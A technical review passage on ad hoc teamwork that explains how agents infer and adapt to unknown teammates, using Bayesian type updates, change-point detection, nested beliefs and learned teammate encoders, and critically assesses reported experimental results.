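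Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used the same method, with an even shorter memory of six rounds, for games with visitors to a science exhibition. They expected people to switch between simple patterns, and HBA's most probable type did change often. Over 20 rounds, it identified an average of 4.45 types in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each lasting about five rounds, and 8.25 in rock-paper-scissors, each lasting about two and a half. People probably changed their approach less often than this, because with such a short memory, even a player who chose at random throughout would seem to switch repeatedly.

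### Detecting the moment of a switch

An agent can instead keep the product posterior, look for signs of a switch, and restart its belief when it finds one. Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019) introduced one such method, ConvCPD, in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents* and tested it in a version of pursuit with two predators and six stationary prey. Both predators must capture the same prey, so the agent has to work out which one its teammate is after. The teammate's type is its current target, which can change during the game.

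ConvCPD turns the recent history into a picture. Each row is a type, each column is a time step, and a cell's brightness shows how probable the teammate's action was under that type. While the teammate keeps one target, the bright cells tend to form a line along one row. When the target changes, the line breaks and continues in another row. A convolutional neural network, the kind commonly used to recognise images, learns from 10,000 simulated examples to detect these breaks and identify the types before and after. The agent then discards all evidence from before the break.

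The results depended heavily on how many steps the network could see:

| Steps in the picture | Correct classifications | Mean squared error in the time of the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 16 | 72% | 2.4 |
| 14 | 53% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 22% | 4.2 |

With 20 steps, the team caught its prey faster than when the agent ignored switches, though not as fast as when it always knew the target. With 14 or 10 steps, the team was slower than when the agent ignored switches. An older Bayesian method for detecting changes did worst. Ravula and colleagues explain that it assumes a teammate's actions follow one fixed distribution between switches, but a predator's moves depend on its position.

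The agent usually doesn't know whether its teammate will ever switch targets, so false alarms matter too. When the teammate kept one target throughout, looking for switches did no significant harm with 20 steps, but it slowed the team down with 14 or 10.

The long picture causes its own delay, because the network looks for a break in the middle. With 20 steps, it detects a switch about ten steps late, which would make it useless with a rock-paper-scissors player who changes patterns every few rounds. The network also needs training examples of switches between known types. The experiments did not include Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's weighted sum, which needs no training and worked well with switches every 10 to 20 steps.

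### Teammates who react to the agent

In these experiments, the teammate's switches did not depend on the agent's actions. A reactive teammate changes its behaviour in response to those actions. It may be learning, returning favours or copying. Strictly speaking, its type stays the same, because a type can include how the teammate reacts to the agent. An agent with the right reactive type on its list can therefore use the ordinary product posterior.

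An agent can lose a lot of reward if it mistakes a reaction to its own moves for a random switch. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who copies its previous move, but it considers only two types of player, "always cooperates" and "always defects", with occasional random switches between them. Defecting is the best response to both types, so the agent defects. The other player then starts defecting too, and the agent concludes that the player has switched types. This new belief correctly predicts the player's next move, but the agent now earns 1 point a round when it could have earned 3 by cooperating throughout.

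Because the teammate reacts, the agent's early moves also affect the evidence it will see. An agent that never cooperates doesn't find out how its partner responds to cooperation. Some early moves also can't be undone, for example when the teammate is one of the trigger types described earlier.

No learning method can always avoid this. Suppose one possible teammate will cooperate only if the agent's first action is A, and another only if it is B. If the agent can't tell them apart beforehand, any first action will permanently lose the cooperation of at least one of them. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games*, examine such limits for partners who adapt.

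### When it pays to lead

The agent can also sometimes lead a reactive teammate to a better way of playing. Suppose two players earn 5 points if they both choose A, 10 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. They have been choosing A, and the teammate always copies the agent's previous action. An agent that predicts the teammate's next action and matches it will choose A forever, earning half of what it could even though all its predictions are correct.

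If the agent switches to B, it earns nothing in that round but 10 in every later one. Over n rounds it earns 10(n − 1) by leading and 5n by following, so leading is better if more than two rounds remain. If the teammate needed to see B three times before copying it, leading would be better only if more than six rounds remained.

The agent may not know whether its teammate will follow. Suppose the teammate copies with probability p and otherwise always chooses A. With n rounds left, the agent can try B for two rounds and go back to A if the teammate hasn't moved. This loses 10 points with a stubborn teammate and gains 5n − 10 with one who copies, so it is worth trying if p is greater than 2/n. With 20 rounds left, the agent breaks even on average when p is 10%.

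HBA can make this calculation if the copying type is on its list and it plans far enough ahead. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy say this kind of planning led HBA and visitors to cooperate in some of the games at the science exhibition.

Leading can also fail if the teammate is trying to lead too. If one player insists on A and the other on B, each may be waiting for the other to follow. To avoid this, the agent has to consider what its teammate believes about it.

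### Beliefs about beliefs

The interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, explicitly represents an agent's beliefs about other agents, including what they observe, what they believe and how they plan. It extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of planning when an agent can't see the full state of its surroundings.

Designers limit the number of levels to keep these beliefs from nesting forever. A level 0 agent doesn't reason about others. A level 1 agent assumes its teammate is at level 0, a level 2 agent assumes its teammate is at level 1, and so on.

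Modeling even a few levels of this reasoning takes a lot of computation. To predict its teammate, the agent has to solve the teammate's planning problem, which contains the teammate's prediction of the agent. If the agent considers ten possible models at each level, with three levels it may have to solve 1,000 planning problems at the lowest one. The agent also doesn't see what its teammate sees, so the number of beliefs the teammate might hold grows as the game goes on. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy judged the available solution methods infeasible for most problems.

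More levels also don't guarantee better teamwork. *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Chandrasekaran, Doshi and colleagues, 2014) describes two agents on a small grid. At level 0, one moves left and the other moves down, and each earns 15, or 30 in total. At level 1, each expects the other to make its level 0 move, and its own best response is to repeat its level 0 move too. The same is true at every higher level. If one had moved right and the other up, they would have earned 40, but neither of those moves is worth making without the other.

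One solution is to add models of level 0 teammates that learn by trial and error. Such a teammate sometimes moves up while exploring, learns that this can bring a high reward, and keeps doing it. With these models, the agents' score in a longer version of the grid task rose from 21.55 to between 35.33 and 53.26, depending on the settings. A team that planned everything together would have scored 58.75.

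### Can two learners both be right?

A simpler approach is for each player to ignore what the other believes and just learn from its actions. This can go badly wrong when both do it. Suppose two players each choose L or R and earn a point if they match. Each assumes that the other picks L with some fixed but unknown probability, and estimates that probability by counting the other's past choices. The first player starts with a slight leaning towards L, and the second with a slight leaning towards R.

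In the first round they choose L and R. Each sees the other choose the door it didn't expect, which is enough to change its prediction, so in the second round they choose R and L. They keep switching this way and never match. Each player's estimate approaches 50%, even though the other player alternates predictably. Tossing coins would have earned them half a point a round on average.

Both players reason correctly from their assumptions, but each assumes that the other follows a fixed probability and doesn't follow one itself. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this kind of contradiction is hard to avoid. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved a more general version. For a large class of two-player repeated games, no beliefs can meet all three of these conditions:

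- Learnability: each player would learn to predict the other's actions if both used strategies that the players consider possible.
- Consistency: each player has a best response that the other player considers possible.
- Diversity: the strategies that the players consider possible are varied enough, and neither player's set leaves out simple variants of what is in the other's.

The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". For any strategy player 1 might use, player 2 has a strategy that would make player 1 regret that choice if player 1 learned to predict player 2 correctly. In the matching game, the twin could always pick the opposite door to player 1's. If player 1's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, those beliefs must effectively rule out the evil twin. But the twin is usually no more complicated than player 1's strategy, so a diverse set of possibilities includes it.

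The result also applies to sets that contain every strategy up to some limit of complexity. To respond optimally to all of them, a player needs a strategy that exceeds the limit, so each player would have to use a strategy more complex than the other thinks possible.

The earlier version of the result covers any game in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives, provided the players care little enough about the future. The matching game is one of these, so the result can hold even when the players share a goal. The two learners above always picked opposite doors by accident. A designer might reasonably leave out a teammate who does this, since a cooperative teammate would never do it on purpose.

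Nachbar stresses that the players' predictions may fail, but doesn't claim that failure is certain or even likely. The learnability condition is also stricter than a team needs, because it covers strategies that neither player would use. An ad hoc agent avoids this problem if its list includes its teammate's real policy, which is easier to arrange when the teammate is simpler than the agent. The risk is greatest when two equally sophisticated learners meet. Kalai and Lehrer's guarantee for such players requires compatible beliefs, and Nachbar's result suggests that the players would have these only if they were already partly coordinated.

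### Inferring who is doing what

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives a practical way to avoid nested beliefs in tasks that players can divide into parts. In its version of Overcooked, two or three cooks prepare a dish through subtasks such as chopping a tomato or putting lettuce on a plate. Under the paper's algorithm, Bayesian Delegation, each cook keeps a belief about which subtask every cook is doing. With two cooks and two subtasks there are four possibilities, because the cooks may work on different subtasks or share one.

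At every step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives zero probability to subtasks that nobody can start yet, and a higher prior to those that the cooks can finish quickly.
2. It updates the belief using every cook's actions. The likelihood of an action a under a subtask is proportional to exp(β × Q(a)), where Q(a) measures how much the action helps to complete that subtask. The number β sets how reliably the agent expects cooks to choose helpful actions.
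3. It picks the most probable division of work and plans its own part. If it shares a subtask, it imagines a single planner controlling both cooks and carries out the moves that this planner would give it.

The agent infers its own role the same way it infers its teammate's, using only what an outside observer could see. Two agents that use this method therefore reach similar beliefs without reasoning about each other's beliefs, although randomness in their planning can cause small differences.

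Wang and colleagues compared it with four alternatives in nine combinations of kitchens and recipes. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, with a limit of 100, so lower is better:

| Agent | Two copies | Three copies | Paired with the other four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.29 | 34.52 | 48.25 |
| Uniform prior, with updating | 50.42 | 56.84 | 48.84 |
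| Same prior, without updating | 37.58 | 41.34 | 50.00 |
| Never shares a subtask | 71.57 | 67.21 | 62.49 |
| Greedy, ignores other cooks | 71.11 | 75.87 | 63.40 |

Much of the advantage came from the prior and from being able to share a subtask. In a kitchen split by a counter, agents that couldn't represent shared subtasks failed because they never deliberately passed ingredients across. When two copies of the agent cooked together, updating the belief saved only about two steps on average. Updating helped more with three cooks, and with a salad that could be assembled in three orders. Without it, one cook might hold a plate and the other the lettuce, each unable to continue until the other put something down.

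The evidence for ad hoc teamwork is weaker. With unfamiliar kinds of partners, Bayesian Delegation was only 1.75 steps faster than the version that never updated, and 0.59 steps faster than the one with a uniform prior. Both differences could be due to chance. All the partners were also variations on one design and had the same list of subtasks, so this test provides little evidence about cooks who divide the work differently.

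### Do people update their beliefs this way?

Wang and colleagues also showed 45 people six short scenes of two cooks and asked them to rate, as each scene unfolded, how likely each cook was to be doing each subtask. Bayesian Delegation's inferences matched the average ratings better than those of the four alternatives. For example, a cook carrying a chopped tomato to a counter might be about to plate it or might be clearing space to chop lettuce, and both the people's and the algorithm's inferences became more certain after a few more steps. But the participants only watched, so the study doesn't show whether they would use such inferences to choose their own actions.

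*Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022) uses data from 145 people who had to act on what they learned. Working in 29 teams of five, they had to identify a thief from five suspects. Each person had one clue that everyone shared and one private clue, and could exchange messages with some or all of their teammates for five minutes. Westby and Riedl modelled each person as tracking their own beliefs and those of the teammates they could talk to.

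This model explained people's final answers significantly better than versions that left out either part, but the practical improvement was small. It predicted 75.1% of answers, compared with 73.0% for a version that tracked only the person's own beliefs.

People also used the information less well than the model, choosing the right suspect 66.2% of the time when the model could reach 77.2% from the same clues and messages. They gave too little weight to vague messages, such as a message that a suspect was probably innocent. They also did worse when they had more teammates to talk to, even though they had access to more information.

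Westby and Riedl conclude that people use Bayesian inference to model their teammates' minds, but their comparison can't establish this because they compared their model mostly with simplified versions of itself and included no rival theory of how people learn. The model also departs from Bayes' rule by reducing the effect of a message on an answer that already seems likely.

Other experiments tested how people handle beliefs about beliefs. Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, reanalysed data from an experiment in which people played a baker who could make hot dogs with a butcher. On a good day, each earned 1.10 if both chose hot dogs. A baker who tried alone earned nothing, and one who baked dinner rolls always earned 1. To maximise expected earnings, the baker should choose hot dogs only if at least 91% sure that the butcher would too.

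All the bakers knew that it was a good day, but they knew different things about the butcher:

- Some didn't know whether the butcher knew.
- Some knew that the butcher knew, but also that the butcher was unaware that they knew.
- For others, the gap was one level higher. The butcher knew that they knew, but didn't know that they knew this.
- The rest heard a public announcement, so everyone knew that everyone knew, and so on without end.

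People rarely tried to coordinate in the first case, usually did after the announcement, and tried about equally often in the two middle cases. Models that reason through a fixed number of levels had trouble explaining this, because in such models the extra level should make a difference.

Krafft and colleagues got the best fit from a model based on common p-belief. Roughly, a fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it has a probability of at least p, everyone thinks there is a probability of at least p that everyone thinks so, and so on. People can infer this without working through each level if they find an event, such as a public announcement, that supports the fact and that everyone is likely to notice whenever it happens. In the model, people try to coordinate with a probability equal to the highest p they can infer. The weakest level determines this p, so a gap at one middle level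 has the same effect as a gap at the next.

The evidence is thin, as Krafft and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their models to only four conditions, chose one setting and one interpretation of the story partly because they improved the fit, and had no separate data for testing. A model with three levels of reasoning, in which people also choose in proportion to their beliefs, had the second-best fit, fairly close to the best.

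## Can an agent identify its teammate without seeing the teammate's actions?

An agent can often identify its teammate from the effects of actions it never sees, by calculating how probable its own observations would be with each type of teammate, allowing for everything it can't see. This usually takes longer than it would if the agent saw the actions. If two types of teammate would lead to the same observations, the agent can't tell them apart unless it does something that makes those observations differ.

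### Updating from the agent's own observations

The standard update uses π(b | H, θ), the probability that a teammate of type θ takes action b after history H. The agent can calculate this only if it knows both the action and the history. A rescue robot in a smoky building may not know which way its teammate turned, or even where the teammate was standing.

The agent can instead use the probability of its own latest observation, z. If a type's actions depend only on the current state, this is

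P(z | a, θ) = Σs Σb Σs′ μθ(s) π(b | s, θ) T(s′ | s, a, b) O(z | s′, a).

Here μθ(s) is the probability of hidden state s, given the agent's observations so far and assuming its teammate is type θ. As before, a is the agent's own action and T gives the probability of each next state s′. O is the probability of observing z in that next state. The formula adds up the probabilities of every combination of state, teammate action and next state that could have produced z. The agent multiplies its belief in θ by the result, then rescales its beliefs to sum to 1. It also updates μθ. If the agent can see everything, only one combination fits, and the update is the standard one.

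Suppose the agent in the door game can't see which door its teammate chooses and learns its rewards only at the end. After each round it hears a sound, which comes from the side of the teammate's door 80% of the time. If the teammate is type A, who picks L with probability 0.9, the agent hears the sound from the left with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For type B, who picks L with probability 0.2, that probability is 0.32. Starting from equal priors, one sound from the left raises the agent's belief in type A to 0.74/1.06, or 70%. Seeing the teammate choose L would have raised it to 82%. If the teammate is type A, the odds in favor of type A typically take about six rounds to reach ten to one, compared with two when the agent sees the door.

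### Inferring actions from changes in the state

Ribeiro, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Helping People on the Fly*, introduced BOPA for the simpler case in which the agent sees the full state but not its teammate's actions. The designer supplies a list of models, each pairing a task with a teammate's policy. After every step, BOPA multiplies its belief in each model by the probability of the latest state change under that model.

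*Ad Hoc Teamwork in Realistic Environments* (Ribeiro, 2025) tested BOPA in a game where two players must press two buttons at the same time. The agent knew three possible layouts and had to infer the real one from its teammate's movements. On a 5×5 grid with an efficient teammate, it needed 5.8 steps on average, compared with 5.3 for an agent that knew the layout and 104.7 for one that moved at random.

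BOPA did worse with teammates that didn't fit its models. When the teammate stood still 30% of the time, BOPA needed 8.5 steps and the informed agent 6.7. With a teammate that moved at random, BOPA averaged 169 steps and the informed agent 86, although individual games varied widely. BOPA treats a random teammate's movements as evidence about the buttons, even though they contain no information about them.

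Another weakness of BOPA is that it picks its action at random from the best responses to its models, in proportion to its belief in each model. In the door game, after one sound from the left, it would pick L 70% of the time and R 30% of the time, and earn 0.57 on average. Always picking L would earn 0.69, and even the safe option would earn 0.6. HBA avoids this problem by comparing the actions' expected values. The later methods ATPO and RecBayes use the same rule as BOPA.

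### When the state is hidden too

If the agent can't see the state either, it has to infer the state and the teammate's policy together. Suppose the teammate is either a fetcher, who comes to the agent's room, or a sorter, who works elsewhere. The teammate starts either nearby or far away, and all four combinations are equally likely. If the teammate is a fetcher who started nearby, the agent has a 90% chance of seeing the teammate within a minute. In each of the other three cases, the chance is 10%.

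If nobody has appeared after a minute, the agent's belief that its teammate is a fetcher should drop from 50% to 36%. If it had assumed that its teammate started nearby, the belief would have dropped to 10%. The agent also needs a separate belief about the state for each type, because a fetcher who hasn't appeared probably started far away (90%), while a sorter's absence isn't evidence of where it started.

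ATPO keeps these separate beliefs. Each model on its list is a POMDP for one combination of task and teammate, with the teammate's policy built into the probabilities of moving between states. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2022) compared ATPO with a version of BOPA that treated the most probable state as certain. ATPO finished faster in a pursuit game with sleeping prey and a very limited view.

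ATPO was also tested in Overcooked, where it could see the full state but not its teammate's actions. It cooked about as many soups as an older method that could see both, and both methods identified the teammate in under ten steps on average. This is probably because changes in the kitchen, such as an onion moving from the counter to the pot, reveal most of what a cook has done.

Seeing more doesn't guarantee good predictions. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tested neural networks designed to adapt to a teammate over several games, and found that they failed to adapt even when given the teammate's true actions. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) reports a similar limit for language models that control agents working with a partner. The best model correctly predicted the type of its partner's next action at most 35.4% of the time with a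 partial view and 45.9% with a full view.

### How much ATPO gains from identifying the right model

*Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho et al., 2023) tested ATPO on 70 models in 11 settings. In most settings, the agent could see only the cells around it and sometimes failed to notice what was there. On average, the correct model became the most probable after about five steps, and its probability reached about 90% after 20.

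The table shows average rewards in five of the settings. The informed agent had the same limited view as ATPO but knew which model was correct. The last agent used ATPO's policies but chose one at random at every step.

| Setting | What the agent had to identify | Informed agent | ATPO | Random choice of policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open grid | Task | 93.4 | 86.5 | 39.9 |
| Pursuit | Task | 88.0 | 82.6 | 47.6 |
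| "MIT" map | Task | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| Pursuit | Teammate | 87.0 | 86.4 | 81.3 |
| Overcooked | Teammate | 39.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 |

Identifying the task was often very useful, but identifying the teammate helped much less in the two settings where only the teammate varied. In pursuit, choosing a policy at random did only about 5 points worse than ATPO, and in Overcooked it did about as well. Each agent played 32 games and scores varied widely, so neither difference is clear. The experiments show that ATPO can recognise a teammate from limited observations, but they provide little evidence that this raised the team's reward.

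Ribeiro and colleagues also rescale the results so that an agent acting at random scores 0% and one that knows everything scores 100%. ATPO scores at least 84% everywhere and 99.5% on the "MIT" map, but choosing a policy at random also scores 99.5% there.

ATPO's guarantee is weak too. In the 2022 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues prove an upper limit on its total loss. For a 50-step game with rewards of up to 100 and a discount factor of 0.95, one term of this limit is 20 million, but the total loss as they define it can't exceed 200,000.

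The main practical obstacle is the number and size of the models. An expert has to write an exact model for every combination of task and teammate, and the agent has to solve each one before play. In the largest setting, with 4,831 states, solving took about 12 hours per model. Adding models also makes the right one harder to find, but ATPO still scored above 70% on the rescaled measure with 32 models of the open grid.

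### Replacing the exact models with a neural network

Ribeiro's thesis introduced a method called ATLPO for larger games, and Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *RecBayes*, present essentially the same method under a new name. It replaces the hand-written models with practice:

1. The agent practises with each known combination of team and task, and learns a policy for it.
2. It records its own actions and observations during games with each combination.
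3. It trains a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to work out which combination produced each recording.

During play, the network's output replaces the Bayesian belief. Training penalises the network for giving the correct combination a low probability, so with enough data and a large enough network, the best it can do is output the true posterior, with each combination's share of the recordings as its prior.

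But that posterior applies to the practice games, where the agent already knew which combination it was playing with. In the door game, an agent that had learned to respond to type A would always pick L in the recordings, and one that had learned to respond to type B would always pick R. The network could then identify the teammate perfectly from the agent's own choices and ignore the sounds. In a real game, an agent that happened to start with L would then assign almost all its probability to type A, whichever type its teammate was. ATPO doesn't have this problem, because the probability of the agent's own action is the same under every model and cancels out. The RecBayes experiments don't show how much this problem matters in practice.

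Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes in level-based foraging and pursuit, on grids with up to 970,200 states. The agent saw only the 5×5 area around itself. It played with three kinds of team, on tasks that differed in the side from which each player had to approach the target. The table gives the average number of steps to finish (lower is better). It includes only one of the two versions of RecBayes, which learn their policies differently. The other did broadly as well.

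| Game and grid | Unknown task: informed agent | Unknown task: RecBayes | Unknown team: informed agent | Unknown team: RecBayes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging, 7×7 | 7.6 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Pursuit, 7×7 | 11.2 | 21.4 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| Foraging, 10×10 | 33.7 | 66.5 | 15.7 | 19.3 |
| Pursuit, 10×10 | 17.5 | 78.7 | 31.8 | 32.7 |

Not knowing the task nearly doubled the time or worse in most cases, but not knowing the team made little difference. Yet teams were harder for the network to identify than tasks. In the thesis, its belief in the correct team never came close to certainty, which Ribeiro attributes to the similarity of the teams' policies. Similar teams probably also require similar responses, so confusing them does little harm. The RecBayes experiments didn't include an agent that chose among the learned policies at random, so they can't show whether identifying the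 team helped.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe most of these results as near-optimal, using a scale on which a random agent scores 0 and the original teammate scores 1. In 7×7 pursuit with an unknown task, RecBayes scores 0.95 even though it takes almost twice as long as the informed agent. The score is high because the random agent took 271 steps. The thesis gives the same result for this version of the method, but its random agent took only 51 steps, which would lower the score to 0.71.

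RecBayes still assumes that the agent has practised with every team it will meet, so it will classify an unfamiliar team as one of the known ones. Ribeiro and colleagues say that people don't fall into a fixed set of types, and that collecting enough practice data with people would raise privacy and consent problems.

### Learning to read unfamiliar conventions in Hanabi

In Hanabi, the agent sees its partner's actions, but it has to infer its own hidden cards and the convention behind its partner's hints. Even if the agent knew the convention, an exact update would have to cover every possible game history. There are millions of possible five-card hands at the start of a two-player game, and far more possible histories later.

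Muglich and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict an agent's hidden cards directly from what the agent had seen and done. The network trained on games played by several policies, with the true cards as labels. It can use the early part of a game to help interpret later hints, without needing an explicit list of conventions.

The experiments used 13 agents trained by self-play and 12 trained with Other-Play. Each belief model was trained on one, six or 12 agents of the same kind, then tested on games played by an agent not in its training set. The models trained on several agents were nearly as accurate as a model trained on the test agent itself.

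This is good evidence that a belief model can interpret some unfamiliar conventions. But the new agents were trained with the same methods as the old ones and may have shared many of their conventions. Muglich and colleagues suggest that the model does better when at least one of the training agents plays well with the new partner, or when the model has learned from many agents.

They used the belief model in two ways. One was to feed its internal state into a new policy while that policy trained with six partners. The other was search, in which the agent drew possible hands from the belief, simulated the rest of the game for each legal move and chose the best. Both used partners from the training group, and the table shows average scores with the remaining agents:

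| Agent | With unfamiliar self-play partners | With unfamiliar Other-Play partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with six partners, no belief model | 10.29 | 17.49 |
| The same agent, with search added | 12.01 | 18.31 |
| Trained with the belief model | 12.36 | 18.30 |
| Trained with the belief model, with search added | 12.47 | 18.41 |

For comparison, these self-play agents averaged 6.26 with each other, and the Other-Play agents averaged 16.88. With self-play partners, training with six partners improved scores more than the belief model did. The belief model added about two points, a gain that is statistically clear with self-play partners but less certain with Other-Play partners.

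A belief model trained only on self-play agents also improved scores with Other-Play partners, from 17.49 to 18.11, or to 18.99 with search. Some of what it learned therefore applied to agents trained with a different method.

Even the best agent scored about half of the 23.97 points that the self-play agents averaged with copies of themselves. One likely reason is that the belief model helps the agent understand its partner's hints but doesn't help the partner understand the agent's. The search also simulates the rest of the game with partners drawn at random from the training group, even when the hints so far suggest a particular convention.

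### When observations can't separate two teammates

If everything the agent observes is equally likely under two teammate types, Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. In the sound version of the door game, this happens if the sound comes from the correct side only half the time. With either type, the sound then comes from the left in half of all rounds, so playing more rounds doesn't help the agent tell the types apart.

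A hidden state can also make two types indistinguishable even when the observations are informative. Suppose the agent listens through two microphones and thinks there is a 50% chance that their cables are swapped. Its teammate is either type A or a new type C, who picks R with probability 0.9. If most sounds seem to come from the left, the teammate could be type A with correct cables or type C with swapped ones. Under both explanations, the sound in each round has a 0.74 probability of seeming to come from the left, so the agent becomes sure that one of them is right but never learns which.

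The agent can resolve this by knocking on the left door itself and listening. One knock makes one of the explanations 80% probable, and three knocks with the same result make it more than 98% probable. Suppose a knock uses up a round in which the agent could have earned 0.6 from the safe option. After one knock, the better door earns an average of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 per round, which is 0.14 more than the safe option, so knocking is worthwhile if at least five more rounds follow.

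An agent that plans with its full belief, as HBA can, would find this move, but ATPO would not. If the teammate is type A, the cables must be correct, so ATPO's policy for type A picks L. If the teammate is type C, they must be swapped, so its policy for type C picks R. Neither policy knocks, because each treats the teammate's type as already known. ATPO therefore picks each door half the time and averages 0.5, less than the safe option.

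HOTSPOT, a system for robots that work with people, gives more weight to gathering information when the robot is unsure about the state. According to Ribeiro, it can also ask its human teammate questions. This should help with the microphones, since the agent is unsure about the cables. But the weight depends only on uncertainty about the state, so a robot that knew the state exactly but not which policy its teammate was following would give no weight to finding out.

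## Do learned teammate models do better than explicit Bayesian updating?

Learned teammate models can handle games that are too large for hand-written types and exact planning, but there is little evidence that they use the same information better than explicit Bayesian updating does. In the most direct comparison, a learned model beat PLASTIC and two similar methods, but those methods were designed to see the whole game and could see only part of it. In a larger benchmark from 2026, teammate models helped in Overcooked, made little difference in foraging and lowered scores in a small version of Hanabi. The benchmark did not include HBA or PLASTIC.

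### From a list of types to a vector

A list of types describes only the teammates on it. In the door game, an agent that knows types A and B, who pick L with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, has no entry for a teammate who picks L with probability 0.55. A single number, the probability of L, would describe all three. Describing most teammates takes more than one number, and designers rarely know which numbers matter, so newer methods use a neural network to find them. This network, called the encoder, turns the history so far into a vector of perhaps ten numbers. The agent's policy takes the vector as an extra input and learns through practice which actions work with which vectors.

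Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a widely used method of this kind, LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling). Its encoder reads only the agent's own observations and actions and produces a vector z. During training, a second network, the decoder, uses z to reconstruct what the teammate is seeing and doing at that moment. The loss at each step is

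(predicted observation − teammate's observation)² − log P(teammate's action | z).

The designer discards the decoder after training. LIAM therefore needs the teammate's observations and actions in training, but not during play.

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in foraging, in a signalling task and in a version of predator-prey where the agent controlled the prey. LIAM generally got more reward than an agent with a memory but no teammate model. In some cases it came close to an agent that was given everything the other players saw and did. The goal was to do well with ten fixed policies that the agent also trained with, so these results are little evidence of how well it would do with strangers.

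A network minimises the second term of LIAM's loss by predicting the teammate's action with the correct probability, given everything the agent has seen. If half the training teammates in the door game are type A and half are type B, the probability of another L after one L is 0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.2 = 0.77. HBA with equal priors would make the same prediction. A well-trained network can therefore reproduce the predictions of Bayesian updating without calculating a posterior, and the mix of training teammates acts as its prior.

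However, a prediction of the next action doesn't show how uncertain the agent is about its teammate. Before the first round, the agent predicts L with probability 0.55, and it would predict the same for a teammate known to pick L 55% of the time. These cases call for different actions in the version of the door game where the safe option ends the round early. Trying a door is worthwhile if the teammate may be type A or type B, because the result is evidence of which type it is, but there is nothing to learn about a teammate already known to pick L 55% of the time. LIAM's vector may distinguish the two cases, but the loss used to train it doesn't require this.

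MeLIBA, which Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, introduced, keeps this uncertainty. It trains with teammates drawn at random from a chosen population, which serves as the prior, and its encoder outputs a probability distribution over vectors. One part of the vector describes the teammate's "character", which stays the same all game. The other describes a "mental state" that can change at every step, such as a count of how often the agent has cooperated. Training maximises

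E[log P(teammate's future actions | vector)] − KL(new belief, previous belief),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first term favours beliefs that predict the teammate's actions for the rest of the game. The second keeps the new belief close to the previous one unless the evidence justifies a move, so the previous belief acts as a prior, as it does in Bayes' rule.

MeLIBA's policy receives the full belief distribution. An earlier method gave its policy a random sample from the belief, which doesn't show how spread out the belief is, so the policy couldn't learn when exploring was worthwhile. Zintgraf and colleagues report that MeLIBA did better than sampling and better than a policy with a memory but no teammate model. MeLIBA keeps the prior, an approximate posterior and the value of information, but it doesn't use named hypotheses, and Kalai and Lehrer's guarantee doesn't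 cover its learned approximation. It also assumes the agent can see the full state and everyone's actions.

### Teams whose members come and go

The methods so far assume a fixed team. Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023), in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, study teams that players can join or leave without warning. Their method, Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL), has three parts:

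1. A recurrent network keeps a vector for each teammate. GPL adds a vector when a teammate arrives and deletes it when the teammate leaves.
2. A graph neural network, which can take any number of players as input, uses these vectors to predict each teammate's next action.
3. A third network estimates the value of each combination of actions by adding up one term for every player and one for every pair of players.

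The agent then averages the value of each of its own actions over the teammates' predicted actions. HBA's first equation does the same, but with a list of types and a planner in place of the networks. GPL has no posterior, since it represents each teammate with a single vector, but it still weights outcomes by their probability. Working with pairs makes the average practical to compute. Nine teammates with five actions each have almost 2 million joint actions, but their 36 pairs have only 900 combinations of actions in total.

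Rahman and colleagues trained agents in teams of up to three and tested them in teams of up to five in foraging and in Wolfpack, a hunting game. In FortAttack, where defenders shoot attackers who try to reach a fort, the limit rose from six players in training to ten in the test. The table shows average rewards in the larger teams:

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
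| Q-learning | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| Q-learning, with predicted actions as inputs | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| Graph network | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Graph network, with predicted actions as inputs | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| GPL, trained by Q-learning | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |

Giving an agent predictions of its teammates' actions as extra inputs sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. GPL, which averages over the predictions, did best in all three games. This suggests that an accurate teammate model is much more useful when the agent also has a sensible way to act on it. But some of the gain may come from GPL's value network also learning from what teammates achieve. In FortAttack, this seems to have taught the agent the value of shooting attackers before it could do so reliably itself. The tests with larger teams used the same kinds of teammate as in training, so they covered new team sizes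 but not new behaviour.

They also compared learned vectors with more explicit beliefs in games where the agent had a limited view. A particle method, which represents a belief as a set of weighted guesses, was better at working out whether unseen teammates were present. But agents with a learned vector earned more reward, because the vector captured the rest of the hidden state and the teammates' actions more accurately.

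### Learning from many partners

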